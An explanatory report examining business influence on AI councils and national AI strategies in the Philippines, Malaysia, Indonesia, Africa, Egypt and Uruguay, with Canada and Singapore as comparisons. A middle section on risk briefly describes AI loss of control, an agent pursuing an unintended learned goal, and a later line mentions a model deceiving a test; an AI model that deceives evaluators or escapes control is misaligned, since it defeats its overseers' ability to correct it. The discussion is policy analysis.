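# Industry-led AI councils in emerging economies and how they frame AI risk

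## What AI councils and national AI strategies are

An AI council is a standing public, private or mixed body that advises on, coordinates or promotes artificial intelligence (AI) policy. A national AI strategy is a government document that sets goals for developing, using and governing AI. Governments in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America have produced a good number of both, and business groups there have set up their own councils.

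These councils matter to AI safety because companies that sell or use AI often gain from light rules and fast adoption. If companies help run a council that helps write the national strategy, the strategy may leave out the risks that concern companies least. The country may then carry the same priorities into international talks. Political scientists call the extreme case regulatory capture, in which policy comes to serve the industry it governs instead of the public. None of these steps is certain, though, and even a council made up entirely of business people can have no effect on policy.

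### Strategies and laws

Unlike a law, a national AI strategy usually gives courts and agencies nothing to enforce, and a new government can drop it without repealing anything. In the Philippines, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. approved the National AI Strategy at a meeting in the presidential palace, without a vote in Congress. The science department had drafted it after consulting experts, agencies, universities and companies, according to *PBBM*, a news release from the Presidential Communications Office. By contrast, *HB 00013*, a bill in the Philippine House of Representatives, would ban harmful uses of AI, including autonomous weapons, and give Filipinos a "Bill of Rights" against harm from AI. Congress has to pass the bill because it would bind people.

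An executive order falls in between. The president can issue one alone to direct government agencies, but a successor can revoke it just as easily. On 12 November 2026, Marcos signed Executive Order 131, which adopted a national framework for governing AI and created a council to coordinate the work (Newsbytes.PH, *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy*, 2026).

Most African countries that have acted on AI have not passed laws on it. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) counted about 13 with strategies or draft policies by July 2025, including Algeria, Egypt, Rwanda and Zambia. They class these documents as soft law, which has no legal force. The African Union's continental strategy of July 2024 is also non-binding, although they see it as groundwork for a binding regional instrument. Bills were pending in only two of the countries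 they discuss. Four Nigerian bills, since merged, had passed a second reading in December 2024, and a Kenyan bill of 2023 would license work on robotics and AI. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) also has non-binding guidelines on AI. Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan (2026) point out in *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* that adoption and enforcement depend on each member state's discretion and capacity.

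Soft law costs little and is quick to produce, which is reason enough for a small ministry to choose it. Many companies also ask for it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a discussion paper for Philippine officials from the US-ASEAN Business Council, which lobbies for American corporations, recommended a "principles-based, non-binding regional approach". So when a government publishes a strategy but no law, that choice alone doesn't show whether it listened to business or simply had few lawyers to spare.

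### What a council can do

Most AI councils are advisory. The Private Sector Advisory Council, a group of business leaders who advise the Philippine president, recommended a National AI Implementation Task Force at a palace meeting on 5 August 2026 (Esguerra, 2026, *PSAC proposes AI task force as PBBM pushes future-ready workforce*). The council had no power to create the task force itself.

Other councils coordinate ministries that would otherwise write separate AI rules, getting them to work from one plan. BusinessWorld's *Think tank urges PHL gov't to issue EO on AI regulation* reports that a research department of the Philippine House asked for a government-wide council to serve as a "coordinating mechanism". Promotion is a looser job that includes running events, training workers and persuading firms to adopt AI. A council may also fund projects, either by handing out grants or by telling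 a ministry which projects deserve money. When companies have seats on the council, its funding decisions need scrutiny because those companies may be applying for the money.

House Bill 13 would keep regulation apart from policy advice. Its proposed Council on Artificial Intelligence would assess the effects of AI systems and guide policy, while a separate Artificial Intelligence Board would oversee how people deploy them. A company with a seat on the board, unlike one on the council, would have some control over the rules it must follow.

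### Three kinds of council, and a test for "industry-led"

The Philippines has an example of each kind.

The Global AI Council Philippines is a private association that calls itself a council. According to *Global AI Council Philippines Convenes at Manila Tech Summit* (2024), published by the state-owned company NDC, it is the local chapter of a US-based group that campaigns for AI education, and its trustees are also its founders. One of those trustees was NDC's general manager, so the association had ties to the state from the start.

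Some AI bodies include business members, but the government creates them and sets the terms on which business takes part. In March 2025 the Philippine government's National Innovation Council approved an AI technical group with members from industry, universities and government. According to DEPDev, the country's planning department, the group's findings would feed into the government's AI policies.

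Another type is the business advisory group attached to a president or a regional organisation. The Private Sector Advisory Council is a presidential one, and the ASEAN Business Advisory Council, which dates from 2001, is a regional one. Each member government appoints three chief executives to the ASEAN council, one of whom represents small and medium-sized firms, and they make recommendations directly to the region's leaders. At one meeting with those leaders, Marcos praised the council for launching an AI Engagement Platform, according to another Presidential Communications Office release.

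A body counts as industry-led to the extent that business sets it up, chairs it, staffs it or pays for it. Five questions bring that out:

1. Who founded it?
2. Who chairs it? The chair usually controls the agenda.
3. Who appoints the members? Whoever appoints them can normally replace them.
4. Who pays for its staff, meetings and studies?
5. What can it decide?

How far business runs a council depends on who founds it, chairs it, appoints its members and pays for it. How much that matters depends on what the council can decide. Governments choose the members of the ASEAN Business Advisory Council, but every member is a chief executive, the chair is one of them, and the group can only make recommendations. It is industry-led in its membership and chair but not in its appointments. The Global AI Council Philippines has private founders who made themselves its trustees, and it decides nothing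 on behalf of the state. Because councils differ in these ways, a judgement about whether one is industry-led has to specify which of the five points it rests on.

A council's funding is often the hardest thing to establish. The accounting and consulting firm PwC Philippines (2025) announced that it had hosted the private council's advisers at its Makati office that June, with the head of a government technology institute among the speakers. Hosting them is a form of support, but it is weak evidence of control.

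A council's name is a poor guide to whether it is a public or private body. Marcos's National Artificial Intelligence Council is a state body that reports to the president, while the Global AI Council Philippines is private. So is the AI Council that the country's outsourcing trade association set up in 2023 to prepare its workforce for generative AI, as the Philippine Star's website reported in *IBPAP forms AI Council* (2023). The US-ASEAN Business Council is a Washington lobby, and the similarly named ASEAN Business Advisory Council is a panel that governments appoint. The two worked together on the 2026 paper. A photograph published with Manila Bulletin's *Shaping the future of artificial intelligence* (2025) shows officers of the Global AI Council Philippines beside the secretaries of science and of information technology at the council's 2025 congress. The photograph is good evidence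 that the council had access to ministers, but it doesn't show whether any minister changed a policy as a result.

### Opportunity framing

Opportunity framing means presenting AI first as a source of growth, jobs and modernisation, with risk as secondary. When DEPDev announced the technical group, it cited a 2023 study by Google and the consultancy Access Partnership that put the possible gain from AI at 2.8 trillion pesos a year by 2030. In November 2026 the Philippine finance secretary called for responsible AI adoption to support jobs and business growth (Silvestre, 2026, *Asean signs digital economy pact as PH pushes responsible AI adoption*).

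A strategy that frames AI as an opportunity can still discuss its dangers. The US-ASEAN Business Council's paper covers cyberattacks, attacks on AI systems, and risks from autonomous AI agents, and it proposes exercises to rehearse for AI-enabled incidents. But it lists cyber threats among the gaps that slow the spread of AI, alongside talent shortages and restrictions on moving data across borders, and the lobby wants governments to treat adoption as a core economic objective. To identify opportunity framing, it therefore helps to look at how a strategy treats risks. A strategy that treats every risk as an obstacle to adoption has no obvious place for risks that might justify slowing down.

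None of this proves business influence, since a finance secretary has his own reasons to talk about jobs. The Google figure is better evidence because a company with a stake in the matter supplied it and a government repeated it, but the government may have sought it out.

### The risks in question

The usual classification of AI risks comes from a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), sorts the risks into three groups.

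Malicious use means deliberately using AI to do harm, through scams, cyberattacks or help with making weapons. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) give an example from Ghana, where somebody used ChatGPT to write comments and articles meant to sway a presidential election, until OpenAI banned the accounts. Malfunctions are failures of the system itself, such as invented facts or faulty code, and they are harder to catch when an AI agent acts on its own. Systemic risks come from AI spreading through a whole society. The clearest example is the effect on jobs. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could affect about 40% of jobs in emerging economies, compared with 60% in advanced ones.

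These three groups can miss risks that national strategies address, because the 2026 edition is narrower than the previous one, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. A government that worries mainly about biased algorithms is naming a real risk, but someone checking its strategy against only the 2026 headings would miss it. The groups also do not match a newer distinction, from 2026, between proximate safety, which concerns present harms such as disinformation, and structural safety, which concerns long-run harms such as concentrated power.

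Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on a very large scale, and it overlaps the three groups of risk rather than forming a fourth. For example, a small group using a chatbot to help make and release a dangerous virus would be malicious use. In 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it, belongs under malfunctions. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that existing systems were not capable of this but were improving in the relevant skills. Some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the required abilities or that monitoring will catch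 the problem first.

Alignment risk is the possibility that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, and nobody had noticed because both goals gave the same result during training. This mistake is harmless in a game, but it could lead to losing control of a far more capable system in charge of something important. Alignment risk is still distinct from catastrophic risk, because a terrorist with a perfectly obedient model poses a catastrophic risk without any alignment failure.

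### Using frontier AI without building it

Countries in the three regions mostly use frontier models that companies elsewhere have built. The main reason is cost. Bengio and colleagues report that developing a leading system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars. Okolo and Raji add that the United States has almost half the world's data centres, that only 37% of people in Africa are online against 67% worldwide, and that many of the best researchers move abroad.

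A government may take less interest in frontier risks when it has no frontier laboratory at home to inspect and AI use is still low. Bengio and colleagues put adoption below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In an opinion piece, *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines*, Ferrer (2026) argues that the country is trying to regulate an AI economy it does not have, implying that the urgent problem is too little AI.

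It could also do the opposite. Segun and colleagues argue that the risks of frontier models are universal, though the harm will not fall equally, and that African countries with fragile institutions may suffer more from some of them. Ferrer's article gives the example of the Philippine outsourcing industry, with 1.57 million workers in 2023 and 7.4% of national output, where AI threatens the routine tasks that defined the business. A country with no frontier company also has less to lose from strict rules on the companies that build these models. That should make such rules easier to support, unless local firms depend on the foreign suppliers or the suppliers have influence with the government. The US-ASEAN Business Council drew up its priorities by consulting members in cloud computing, enterprise software and semiconductors, so foreign suppliers have at least a channel to governments.

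### The countries compared

The comparison covers emerging economies in the three regions, including Indonesia and the Philippines; Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda; and Brazil, Chile and Mexico. All eight governments nominated someone to the panel that advised Bengio and colleagues, so each has had a nominee close to the international discussion of catastrophic risk. The comparison covers the Philippines in the most detail because business proposals there coincided with a presidential order on the same subject.

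This report uses Singapore and Canada only for comparison. Singapore is a member of ASEAN, but more than half of its working-age population uses AI tools. Okolo and Raji count Canada among the countries where computing power, data and expertise are concentrated. Segun and colleagues list both among the states that set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test AI systems and study their risks. The two countries show what governments do about frontier AI when they have the money and staff to examine it. This helps identify what is missing in the Philippines or Kenya, but it is a poor guide to what is typical there.

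## Who appoints, chairs and sits on the councils

Governments and international organisations set up most of the AI councils described here. Companies usually join later as members or sponsors, and some councils have a chair from business. The table compares eight bodies on the five questions about founding, chairing, appointment, money and power, and includes three more from Canada and Singapore for reference. "Business" covers companies, investors and trade associations, and "civil society" covers charities and foundations. A dash means that the answer is unclear from public announcements.

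| Body | Set up by | Chair | Members chosen by | Staff and money | What it can do | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyMahir National AI Council for Industry (Malaysia, 2025) | Two state agencies | — | — | A state agency is the secretariat | Coordinates training and pilot projects | — |
| AI Malaysia, or AIM (2025) | ASEAN Business Advisory Council's Malaysian arm | Goh Peng Ooi (president) | — | Companies sponsored the launch | Promotes AI | Boston Consulting Group on founding committee |
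| AI Malaysia Berhad (2026) | Government | Aireen Omar, former airline executive | — | State corporation | Coordinates the national action plan | — |
| KORIKA (Indonesia) | — | Hammam Riza, professor and former agency head | — | — | Promotes AI and forms partnerships | — |
| Africa AI Council (2025) | Smart Africa, an alliance of governments | — | Smart Africa, African Union Commission, UN telecoms agency | Rwandan centre and the firm Qhala | Recommends | 15: 7 ministers, 5 business, 1 academic, 2 civil society |
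| National Council for AI (Egypt, 2019) | Cabinet | Communications minister | — | — | Develops the strategy, recommends policy | Officials, academics and business people |
| Business Council for the Ethics of AI (Uruguay, 2026) | UNESCO with companies | Carlos Acle, IT trade chamber | — | — | Promotes good practice | Board of 5, all business |
| UNESCO's global business council | UNESCO | Microsoft and Telefónica | — | — | Promotes good practice | Companies |
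| National Council on AI (Canada, 2026) | Prime minister | — | Prime minister | Prime minister's department | Advises | 13: 7 business, 3 research, 3 public service |
| Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data (Singapore, 2018) | Government | — | — | — | Advises on a governance framework | Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, local firms, others |
| National AI Council (Singapore, 2026) | Government | Prime minister | — | — | Sets direction, commissions projects | 7, all ministers |

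Only AIM, the Uruguayan council and UNESCO's global council are industry-led on more than one point. All three lack public powers.

### Malaysia and Indonesia

Two state agencies run Malaysia's MyMahir National AI Council for Industry, although its name suggests a business group. Talent Corporation Malaysia (TalentCorp), a think tank under the Human Resources Ministry, launched it in May 2025 with the National AI Office, which was under the Digital Ministry. TalentCorp is the secretariat, and a monitoring unit tracks the council's work and reports to the ministers, according to Malaysiakini's *TalentCorp and MyDIGITAL launch MyMahir National AI Council* (2025), a press release that TalentCorp supplied. The release lists no company members.

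Companies can still influence the council's work, since its pilot projects start from problems that firms submit and one of its four areas of work is aligning policy and funding. The council is mostly concerned with jobs. TalentCorp estimates that AI will significantly affect 620,000 of them, or 18% of the formal sector, within three to five years. The Star's *AI council set up to ‘drive workforce growth’* reports that the human resources minister, Steven Sim, said at the opening meeting that the Digital Ministry leads many AI initiatives with major companies. If so, firms and officials probably hold most of their discussions outside this council.

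Two other Malaysian bodies have nearly the same name. AI Malaysia, or AIM, is a business platform, while AI Malaysia Berhad is a state corporation ("Berhad" marks a limited company).

The Malaysian arm of the ASEAN Business Advisory Council launched AIM in 2025 to connect firms with AI research. The technology company Silverlake was the main sponsor of the launch, and AmBank, CIMB and Axiata also supported it. Boston Consulting Group sits on the founding committee and helps develop the agenda, according to ASEAN-BAC Malaysia's *Malaysia Launches AI Malaysia (AIM) on Path to AI-powered Growth* (2025). AIM is therefore industry-led, since a business body founded it and, as far as the names are public, businesses fund it and sit on its committee. But four ministries also supported the launch, and the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, gave the keynote speech. AIM can't make policy, but it wants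 to be "a leading voice at global AI forums".

AI Malaysia Berhad has the public authority. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim launched it on 28 July 2026 as a permanent corporation under the Digital Ministry, according to GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute*. It replaced the National AI Office, which had backed AIM a year earlier.

AI Malaysia's main job is to coordinate the National AI Action Plan for 2026 to 2030, which has 28 initiatives involving many ministries. It monitors their progress and deals with problems that no single ministry can solve. According to its *FAQ*, the corporation has six functions, including AI strategy, governance, international affairs and a new AI safety institute. One organisation therefore promotes AI, advises on its rules and assesses its risks. House Bill 13 in the Philippines would instead give policy advice and regulation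 to separate bodies. The Malaysian arrangement needs fewer specialists and makes ministries less likely to write conflicting rules. The drawback is that one board is responsible for both fast adoption and safety, even when they conflict.

Business people lead that board and its staff. The chair, Aireen Omar, joined the airline AirAsia in 2006 and became its chief executive in 2012. She later ran the investment and ventures division of its parent group, Capital A, according to Sinar Daily's *Aireen Omar concludes 20-year chapter with Capital A*. Arzumy Md Yusof became chief executive on 23 November 2026. He came from Fave, part of the payments company Pine Labs, and had helped start several Malaysian technology firms, according to Astro Awani's *AI Malaysia lantik Arzumy Md Yusof sebagai Ketua Pegawai Eksekutif*.

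Gobind is open about wanting people like this. In June 2026 the Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation, another agency in his portfolio, made the technology entrepreneur Ganesh Kumar Bangah its chairman. Gobind said that Ganesh's experience would help it align government priorities with industry needs, according to Business Today's *MDEC Appoints Tech Industry Veteran Ganesh Bangah As Chairman* (2026). A former executive may no longer have a stake in the company, so appointing one is weaker evidence of business influence than appointing a serving executive. But these careers make it likely that the people in charge see AI policy much as company managers would.

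In September 2026, the day after its board first met, AI Malaysia Berhad said that governance and safety should make innovation easier and not stand in its way, as reported in Astro Awani's *Tadbir urus AI perlu pacu, bukan halang inovasi* (2026). In the same statement, Aireen promised speed, discipline and real economic and social results, but the corporation also listed an AI governance bill and the safety institute among its current priorities. It also has seven working groups, with members from technology, industry, universities, government agencies and civil society, according to AI Malaysia's *National AI Action Plan 2026*.

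Indonesia's KORIKA, an association for AI research and industrial innovation, mixes public and private roles more thoroughly. It works with government, industry, universities and investors. Its chair, Hammam Riza, is an AI professor who headed the state technology agency BPPT from 2019 to 2021 (WAN-IFRA, *Prof. Dr. Hammam Riza*). In 2024 Bambang Brodjonegoro was both head of its supervisory board and president commissioner of the telecoms company Telkom (InfoKomputer, *KORIKA Gelar Ajang AIIS 2024 Percepat Pertumbuhan AI di Indonesia*, 2024). One of its directors, Andreas Tjendra, is a delegate for the ASEAN Business Advisory Council (RMIT alumni page, *KORIKA*).

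Although its chair is a professor, KORIKA also has projects of its own to promote. It signed an agreement with the company Lintasarta to apply AI in Indonesian industry, which the partners presented as support for the national AI strategy (InfoKomputer, *Lintasarta dan KORIKA Bikin Solusi Industri Berbasis AI di Indonesia*). In September 2025 it launched a chatbot for state-owned companies, public institutions and small businesses (VOI, *Korika Launches Korika Chat, Local GenAI Plantform For Access To Public Information*, 2025). The chatbot gives KORIKA a reason to want public institutions to adopt AI quickly.

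### The Africa AI Council and Egypt's national council

Smart Africa, an alliance of about 40 governments, announced its Africa AI Council in February 2025 and the names of the 15 members that November. It selected them with the African Union Commission and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, after an open call that drew more than 400 applications from people of 57 nationalities. Seven members are the ministers responsible for information and communications technology in Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. The other eight are "independent members", according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), which is a press release from the organisers:

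- Paulin Basinga, Africa director of the Gates Foundation
- Karim Beguir, founder and chief executive of the AI company InstaDeep
- Yasser Shaker, chief executive of the telecoms company Orange in the Middle East and Africa
- Chenai Chair, director of the Masakhane African Languages Hub
- Akua Gyekye, head of government affairs for Africa at Microsoft
- Vukosi Marivate, professor of data science at the University of Pretoria
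- Walid Naffati, chief executive and editor-in-chief of the Tunisian publication Tunisie Haut Débit
- Alex Okosi, Google's managing director for sub-Saharan Africa

"Independent" here can only mean independent of governments, since five of the eight independent members come from companies. Three of those companies, Google, Microsoft and Orange, are multinationals with headquarters outside Africa. Gyekye handles Microsoft's relations with governments, and on the council she sits with seven ministers who help decide how their countries will regulate and buy technology. The ministers and business people together hold 12 of the 15 seats. No member comes from a trade union, a consumer group or a human rights organisation.

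The counts depend on some judgement calls. Marivate could count as business because he also co-founded a company, Lelapa AI. Naffati could be left out of the business group, since running a media business is very different from selling AI. Making both changes would still leave five members in the group. Bengio and colleagues had the same difficulty when they listed the outside reviewers of their 2026 assessment, and they put NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology companies, under civil society.

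Business did not found this council, and governments hold nearly half its seats. The council can only make recommendations. Smart Africa's board gave it its mandate. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda chairs that board, which consists largely of heads of state but also has private-sector members.

The work behind the council is further from government control. Smart Africa brought in Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which works with the World Economic Forum, and a company called Qhala to develop the council's strategy and operations. With startup funding from the Gates Foundation, Qhala is writing a toolkit for governing AI, an index of how ready each country's workers are, and a framework for an African research centre, according to Capital Business' *Africa AI Council launched to boost continental competitiveness*. The Gates Foundation is a charity, so this isn't industry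 funding, but the foundation has two ways to influence the result, because it helped pay for the council's groundwork and its Africa director has a seat, while companies like Google have one.

Egypt's National Council for Artificial Intelligence is older and more closely tied to the state. The cabinet approved it in November 2019, with members from government bodies and independent experts, according to the council's *Egypt National AI Strategy* (2021). The minister of communications chairs it. Members also include "practitioners from leading businesses", according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt adds quantum computing to AI council mandate*, but the article gives no names or numbers, so it is unclear how many seats business holds.

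Egypt's council has more duties than the Africa AI Council. It develops the national strategy, sets priorities for using AI, recommends laws and economic policies, and reviews international agreements. The International Science Council (2026) says the Egyptian council drafted the country's first strategy. The cabinet has since added quantum computing and biotechnology to the council's remit, partly to support startups. Because a minister chairs a council with so many duties, a company that wants to change Egypt's AI policy has more to gain from persuading the minister than from a majority on the council.

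### Uruguay and UNESCO's business council

Business people chair and fill the board of Uruguay's Business Council for the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which took office in March 2026. Its president, Carlos Acle, comes from CUTI, the chamber that represents the country's information technology firms. The other four members come from the software and consulting firm Quanam, the telecoms operators Tigo and ANTEL, and Microsoft, according to Quanam (2026). ANTEL is state-owned. No academic or civil society group has a seat on the board, although the council is meant to connect businesses with universities and public authorities, according to Digital Watch's *Uruguay launches Latin America’s first national AI ethics business council* (2026).

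The idea for the Uruguayan council came from UNESCO, which picked Uruguay as the pilot country for Latin America and promoted the first exploratory meeting. The state's digital agency, AGESIC, took part in that meeting. The council follows UNESCO's global business council on AI ethics, which Microsoft and Telefónica co-chair and whose members include Salesforce, Lenovo and the food company Grupo Bimbo. Quanam says the Uruguayan council's mission includes helping to "shape the regional regulatory landscape". Quanam wrote this while promoting its own vice presidency, so the claim may be inflated, but it shows that at least one member sees the council as a way to influence regulation as well as share good practice.

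The council has milder plans for 2026, which are to build ethics into everyday business, train staff, and make Uruguay the region's reference point for governing AI. It follows UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which stresses human rights, transparency and non-discrimination. A council like this might well catch a bank whose software unfairly rejects loan applicants, but nothing in its programme deals with frontier models.

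The governments of Brazil, Chile and Mexico each chose one person for the panel that advises Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*. Brazil chose André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho, a computer scientist at the University of São Paulo, and Chile chose Raquel Pezoa, an academic at the Federico Santa María Technical University. Mexico chose José Ramón López Portillo, managing director of a company called LobsterTel, according to the UK government's July 2025 membership notice for the panel. The Philippines had not yet named anyone. Of the eight emerging economies compared here, only Mexico had a nominee from a private company, but one appointment is too few to show a pattern.

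### Canada and Singapore as yardsticks

On 2 October 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a National Council on Artificial Intelligence with 13 members. Business has more of its seats than on the Africa AI Council. Seven members come mainly from companies or finance:

- Ajay Agrawal, co-founder of the investment firm Intrepid Growth Partners
- Sanja Fidler, who formerly led a laboratory at the chipmaker Nvidia
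- John Graham, chief executive of the pension investor CPP Investments
- Jordan Jacobs, co-founder of the venture capital firm Radical Ventures
- Eric Lamarre, an adviser at the consultancy McKinsey
- Louis Vachon, former head of the National Bank of Canada
- Michelle Zatlyn, co-founder of the internet company Cloudflare

Three members come from research: Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international assessment; Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and AI alignment; and Valérie Pisano, who runs the AI institute Mila. The remaining three are a senator, a former national security adviser and the head of a new government digital agency. *Federal government launches new national AI council* (Nichols, 2026) gives most of these affiliations.

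Canada's prime minister chose the members of the National Council on Artificial Intelligence. They are supported by a small team in the Privy Council Office, the department that serves him, and ministers remain responsible for policy decisions. The council's mandate covers faster adoption of AI, Canadian "national champions" and infrastructure, but also advice on making AI safer, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

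Canada's council included AI safety researchers despite its business majority. The person who picked the members wanted some there. No member of the Africa AI Council works in AI safety, although business has only a third of the seats, so the number of company seats can't explain the difference. Part of the explanation could be that Canada has several leading AI researchers to choose from, including Bengio, one of the best known anywhere.

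Singapore's Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data, which first met in 2018, included Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and the heads of local companies. It commented on a framework for responsible AI that the country's data protection commission had drafted, and it asked for wider consultation, according to Biometric Update's *Singapore Advisory Council calls for broader consultation for AI governance*. A minister also thanked users, academics and officials for attending, so companies weren't the only participants.

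The National AI Council that Singapore announced in February 2026 has no company members. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong chairs it, and the other six members are ministers, including those for health, manpower and digital development. But its purpose is to speed up AI. It commissions "AI Missions" in manufacturing, connectivity, finance and healthcare, and is supposed to remove obstacles by "unlocking" regulations and resources, according to Mothership's *S'pore to establish National AI Council, to be chaired by PM Wong* (2026). In the budget speech announcing the council, Wong also offered firms more generous tax relief on AI spending, up to 50,000 Singapore dollars a year. Since ministers can favour adoption without company members on the council, similar priorities in a Malaysian or African council are weak evidence that its business members put them there.

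### Whether anyone works on frontier safety

Canada's council has two members who clearly work on the safety of frontier models. Bengio leads LawZero, a laboratory for safer AI that Canada and Germany help to fund, and Hadfield is a professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University. Researchers have interests too, and a laboratory with government funding may want more. But these two can explain to the rest of the council how a new model might deceive a test.

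None of the 15 members of the Africa AI Council has a job like that. Google and Microsoft build or sell frontier models and have reviewed drafts of Bengio's assessment, Google through its DeepMind laboratory. But their people on the council run Google's business in sub-Saharan Africa and handle Microsoft's government relations there. They could ask safety colleagues for help, but safety work isn't their job. Marivate is a data scientist, and Chair's organisation works on African languages. In Uruguay, Quanam's vice president is a compliance officer, whose work is closer to company ethics than to testing models.

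The three Malaysian bodies have not published enough names to show whether AI safety specialists sit on them. AI Malaysia Berhad includes a safety institute, so it may hire such specialists even if its directors have other backgrounds.

The councils' closest links to frontier safety are through the panel of government nominees. Hammam Riza, the chair of KORIKA, is Indonesia's nominee. Rwanda's is Crystal Rugege, who heads the centre that helped to design the Africa AI Council. Nigeria's is Olubunmi Ajala, an adviser to Bosun Tijani, the communications minister, who holds one of that council's seven ministerial seats. Qhala reviewed the 2026 assessment as a company. The nominees and Qhala have had the chance to read and comment on evidence about biological weapons and loss of control, and panel members are supposed to share the findings at home. But the panel gives only technical feedback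 and does not run safety tests. There is also no public record that Rugege or Riza has put these risks on a council's agenda.

The design of Smart Africa's call for members probably explains the gap at least as much as a shortage of specialists does, although only the full list of applicants could settle that. The call drew more than 400 applicants and sought members in six areas: infrastructure, data, markets, talent, investment and governance. Safety would have had to come under governance. Some people with relevant knowledge were available. The African Centre for Technology Studies and AI Safety Asia both reviewed the 2026 assessment, and its senior advisers included Teresa Ludermir of the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil and Alvaro Soto of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile. Adoption of AI is also low enough in much of Africa that other subjects may have seemed more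 urgent.

### What a roster cannot show

A council's membership list doesn't show the influence its members have elsewhere. CUTI, the Uruguayan trade chamber, leads the business council on AI ethics. When the government agency AGESIC invited outsiders to discuss a revision of the national AI strategy, a CUTI representative also moderated one of the discussion groups, with nine people from seven institutions, according to minutes the government published. A moderator can steer a conversation, but an AGESIC official took the notes for the record, and participants could ask for corrections. This meeting was closer to the writing of policy than the business council is.

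Membership lists also leave out the people who prepare the councils' work. Members of the Africa AI Council may spend a few days a year on it, while Qhala's staff write the governance toolkit that the members will discuss. Whoever writes the first draft usually has the advantage, because busy members tend to edit what is in front of them. Boston Consulting Group has a similar advantage at AIM, where it sits on the committee and helps develop the agenda.

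Governments can also use councils to influence companies. A minister who wants local firms to adopt AI or accept new rules has good reason to put their chief executives on a council and get their agreement in public. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind, has said that the country needs a place where all sectors can discuss the risks they face, and his working groups may be meant to provide one. Outsiders cannot tell whether ministers are using a council to persuade business or the reverse.

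Even a documented request that matches a later policy may be weak evidence of influence. Agrawal, a businessman, sat on the task force that advised Canada's government before it wrote its AI strategy, and he recommended ambitious "moonshot" projects. The government then gave him a seat on the new council, which is supposed to help generate "AI-focused missions". His recommendation may be the source of that idea, but Carney's officials could also have taken it from Singapore, which had launched its own AI missions eight months earlier under a council made up only of ministers.

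## From business proposal to presidential order in the Philippines

On 5 August 2026 a group of business leaders advised President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. to create a single body to coordinate the country's work on AI. On 12 November he signed Executive Order 131, which created one. Although the order came only 99 days after the business proposal, the idea had already come up within government. A researcher in the House of Representatives had recommended a similar body 18 months before the business leaders did, and Marcos's planning department already had a draft of the framework that the order adopted.

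### The business groups

The business leaders belong to the Private Sector Advisory Council (PSAC). Marcos set it up in 2022 to recommend policies that would serve his economic priorities, according to Esguerra. Its strategic convener is Sabin Aboitiz, president and chief executive of the Aboitiz Group, a conglomerate with businesses in power, banking and food.

PSAC works through sector groups. Myla Villanueva, who chairs the technology company MDI Group Holdings, leads the digital infrastructure group. At a meeting with Marcos in 2026, her group asked the government to prioritise connecting rural clinics and state universities to the national fibre network, noting that this would also make broadband more commercially viable in the surrounding areas. At the same meeting, Dennis Anthony Uy, chief executive of the broadband company Converge, presented a plan for undersea cables that Converge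 would build with Globe and PLDT, according to *PSAC Digital Infrastructure Presents Resilience And Connectivity Agenda To PBBM*, an article on the website of the conglomerate Aboitiz. Rural clinics may well need the connections, but broadband companies would also gain from them.

On the five-part test, PSAC is industry-led in its membership and its convener. The president founded it, though, and it can only recommend.

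The Global AI Council Philippines, a private association, is separate from PSAC. It has access to ministers, but PSAC presents its proposals to the president in person.

### Earlier plans for a coordinating body

The trade department published the first national AI roadmap in 2021, and a second edition followed in 2024, according to *Philippine AI Governance* (Enriquez, 2025). The second edition called for a committee of experts in AI and data ethics to oversee how people use AI, check that they comply with the rules and advise on regulation, according to the OECD's database of national AI policies. These duties are closer to a regulator's than anything in PSAC's later proposal. Marcos had taken no executive action on AI by April 2025, and Enriquez described Philippine AI governance as "stuck in neutral".

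In February 2025 Ephraim Valenzuela, of the House's policy and budget research department, recommended an executive order to govern AI until Congress passed a law. The order would also create a government-wide AI council. Valenzuela complained that agencies worked separately and each pushed its own AI agenda, according to BusinessWorld. PSAC later gave nearly the same reason for its task force.

The National Innovation Council, a government body that sets innovation policy, approved an AI think tank on 26 March 2025 and put the science department in charge. Arsenio Balisacan, the planning secretary and the council's vice chair, said the country urgently needed a national policy to align public and private efforts, according to DEPDev. *AI Governance with Purpose* (2025), on the website of former information technology undersecretary Jocelle Batapasigue, describes what seems to be the same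 think tank as a committee of government agencies and private-sector representatives. Batapasigue claims some credit for it and lists a draft AI governance framework among the plans she worked on. Officials were therefore planning such a framework by August 2025, a year before PSAC's proposal.

Marcos approved the science department's National AI Strategy on 20 May 2025, less than eight weeks after the innovation council's decision. The strategy covers infrastructure, workforce, innovation and data governance, according to Newsbytes.PH. Marcos had also asked for a governance framework. At a later council meeting, Balisacan again called for a unified strategy, this time to "align efforts, reduce inefficiencies" and get more out of AI, according to Daily Guardian's *NIC approves reforms to boost startups and AI*.

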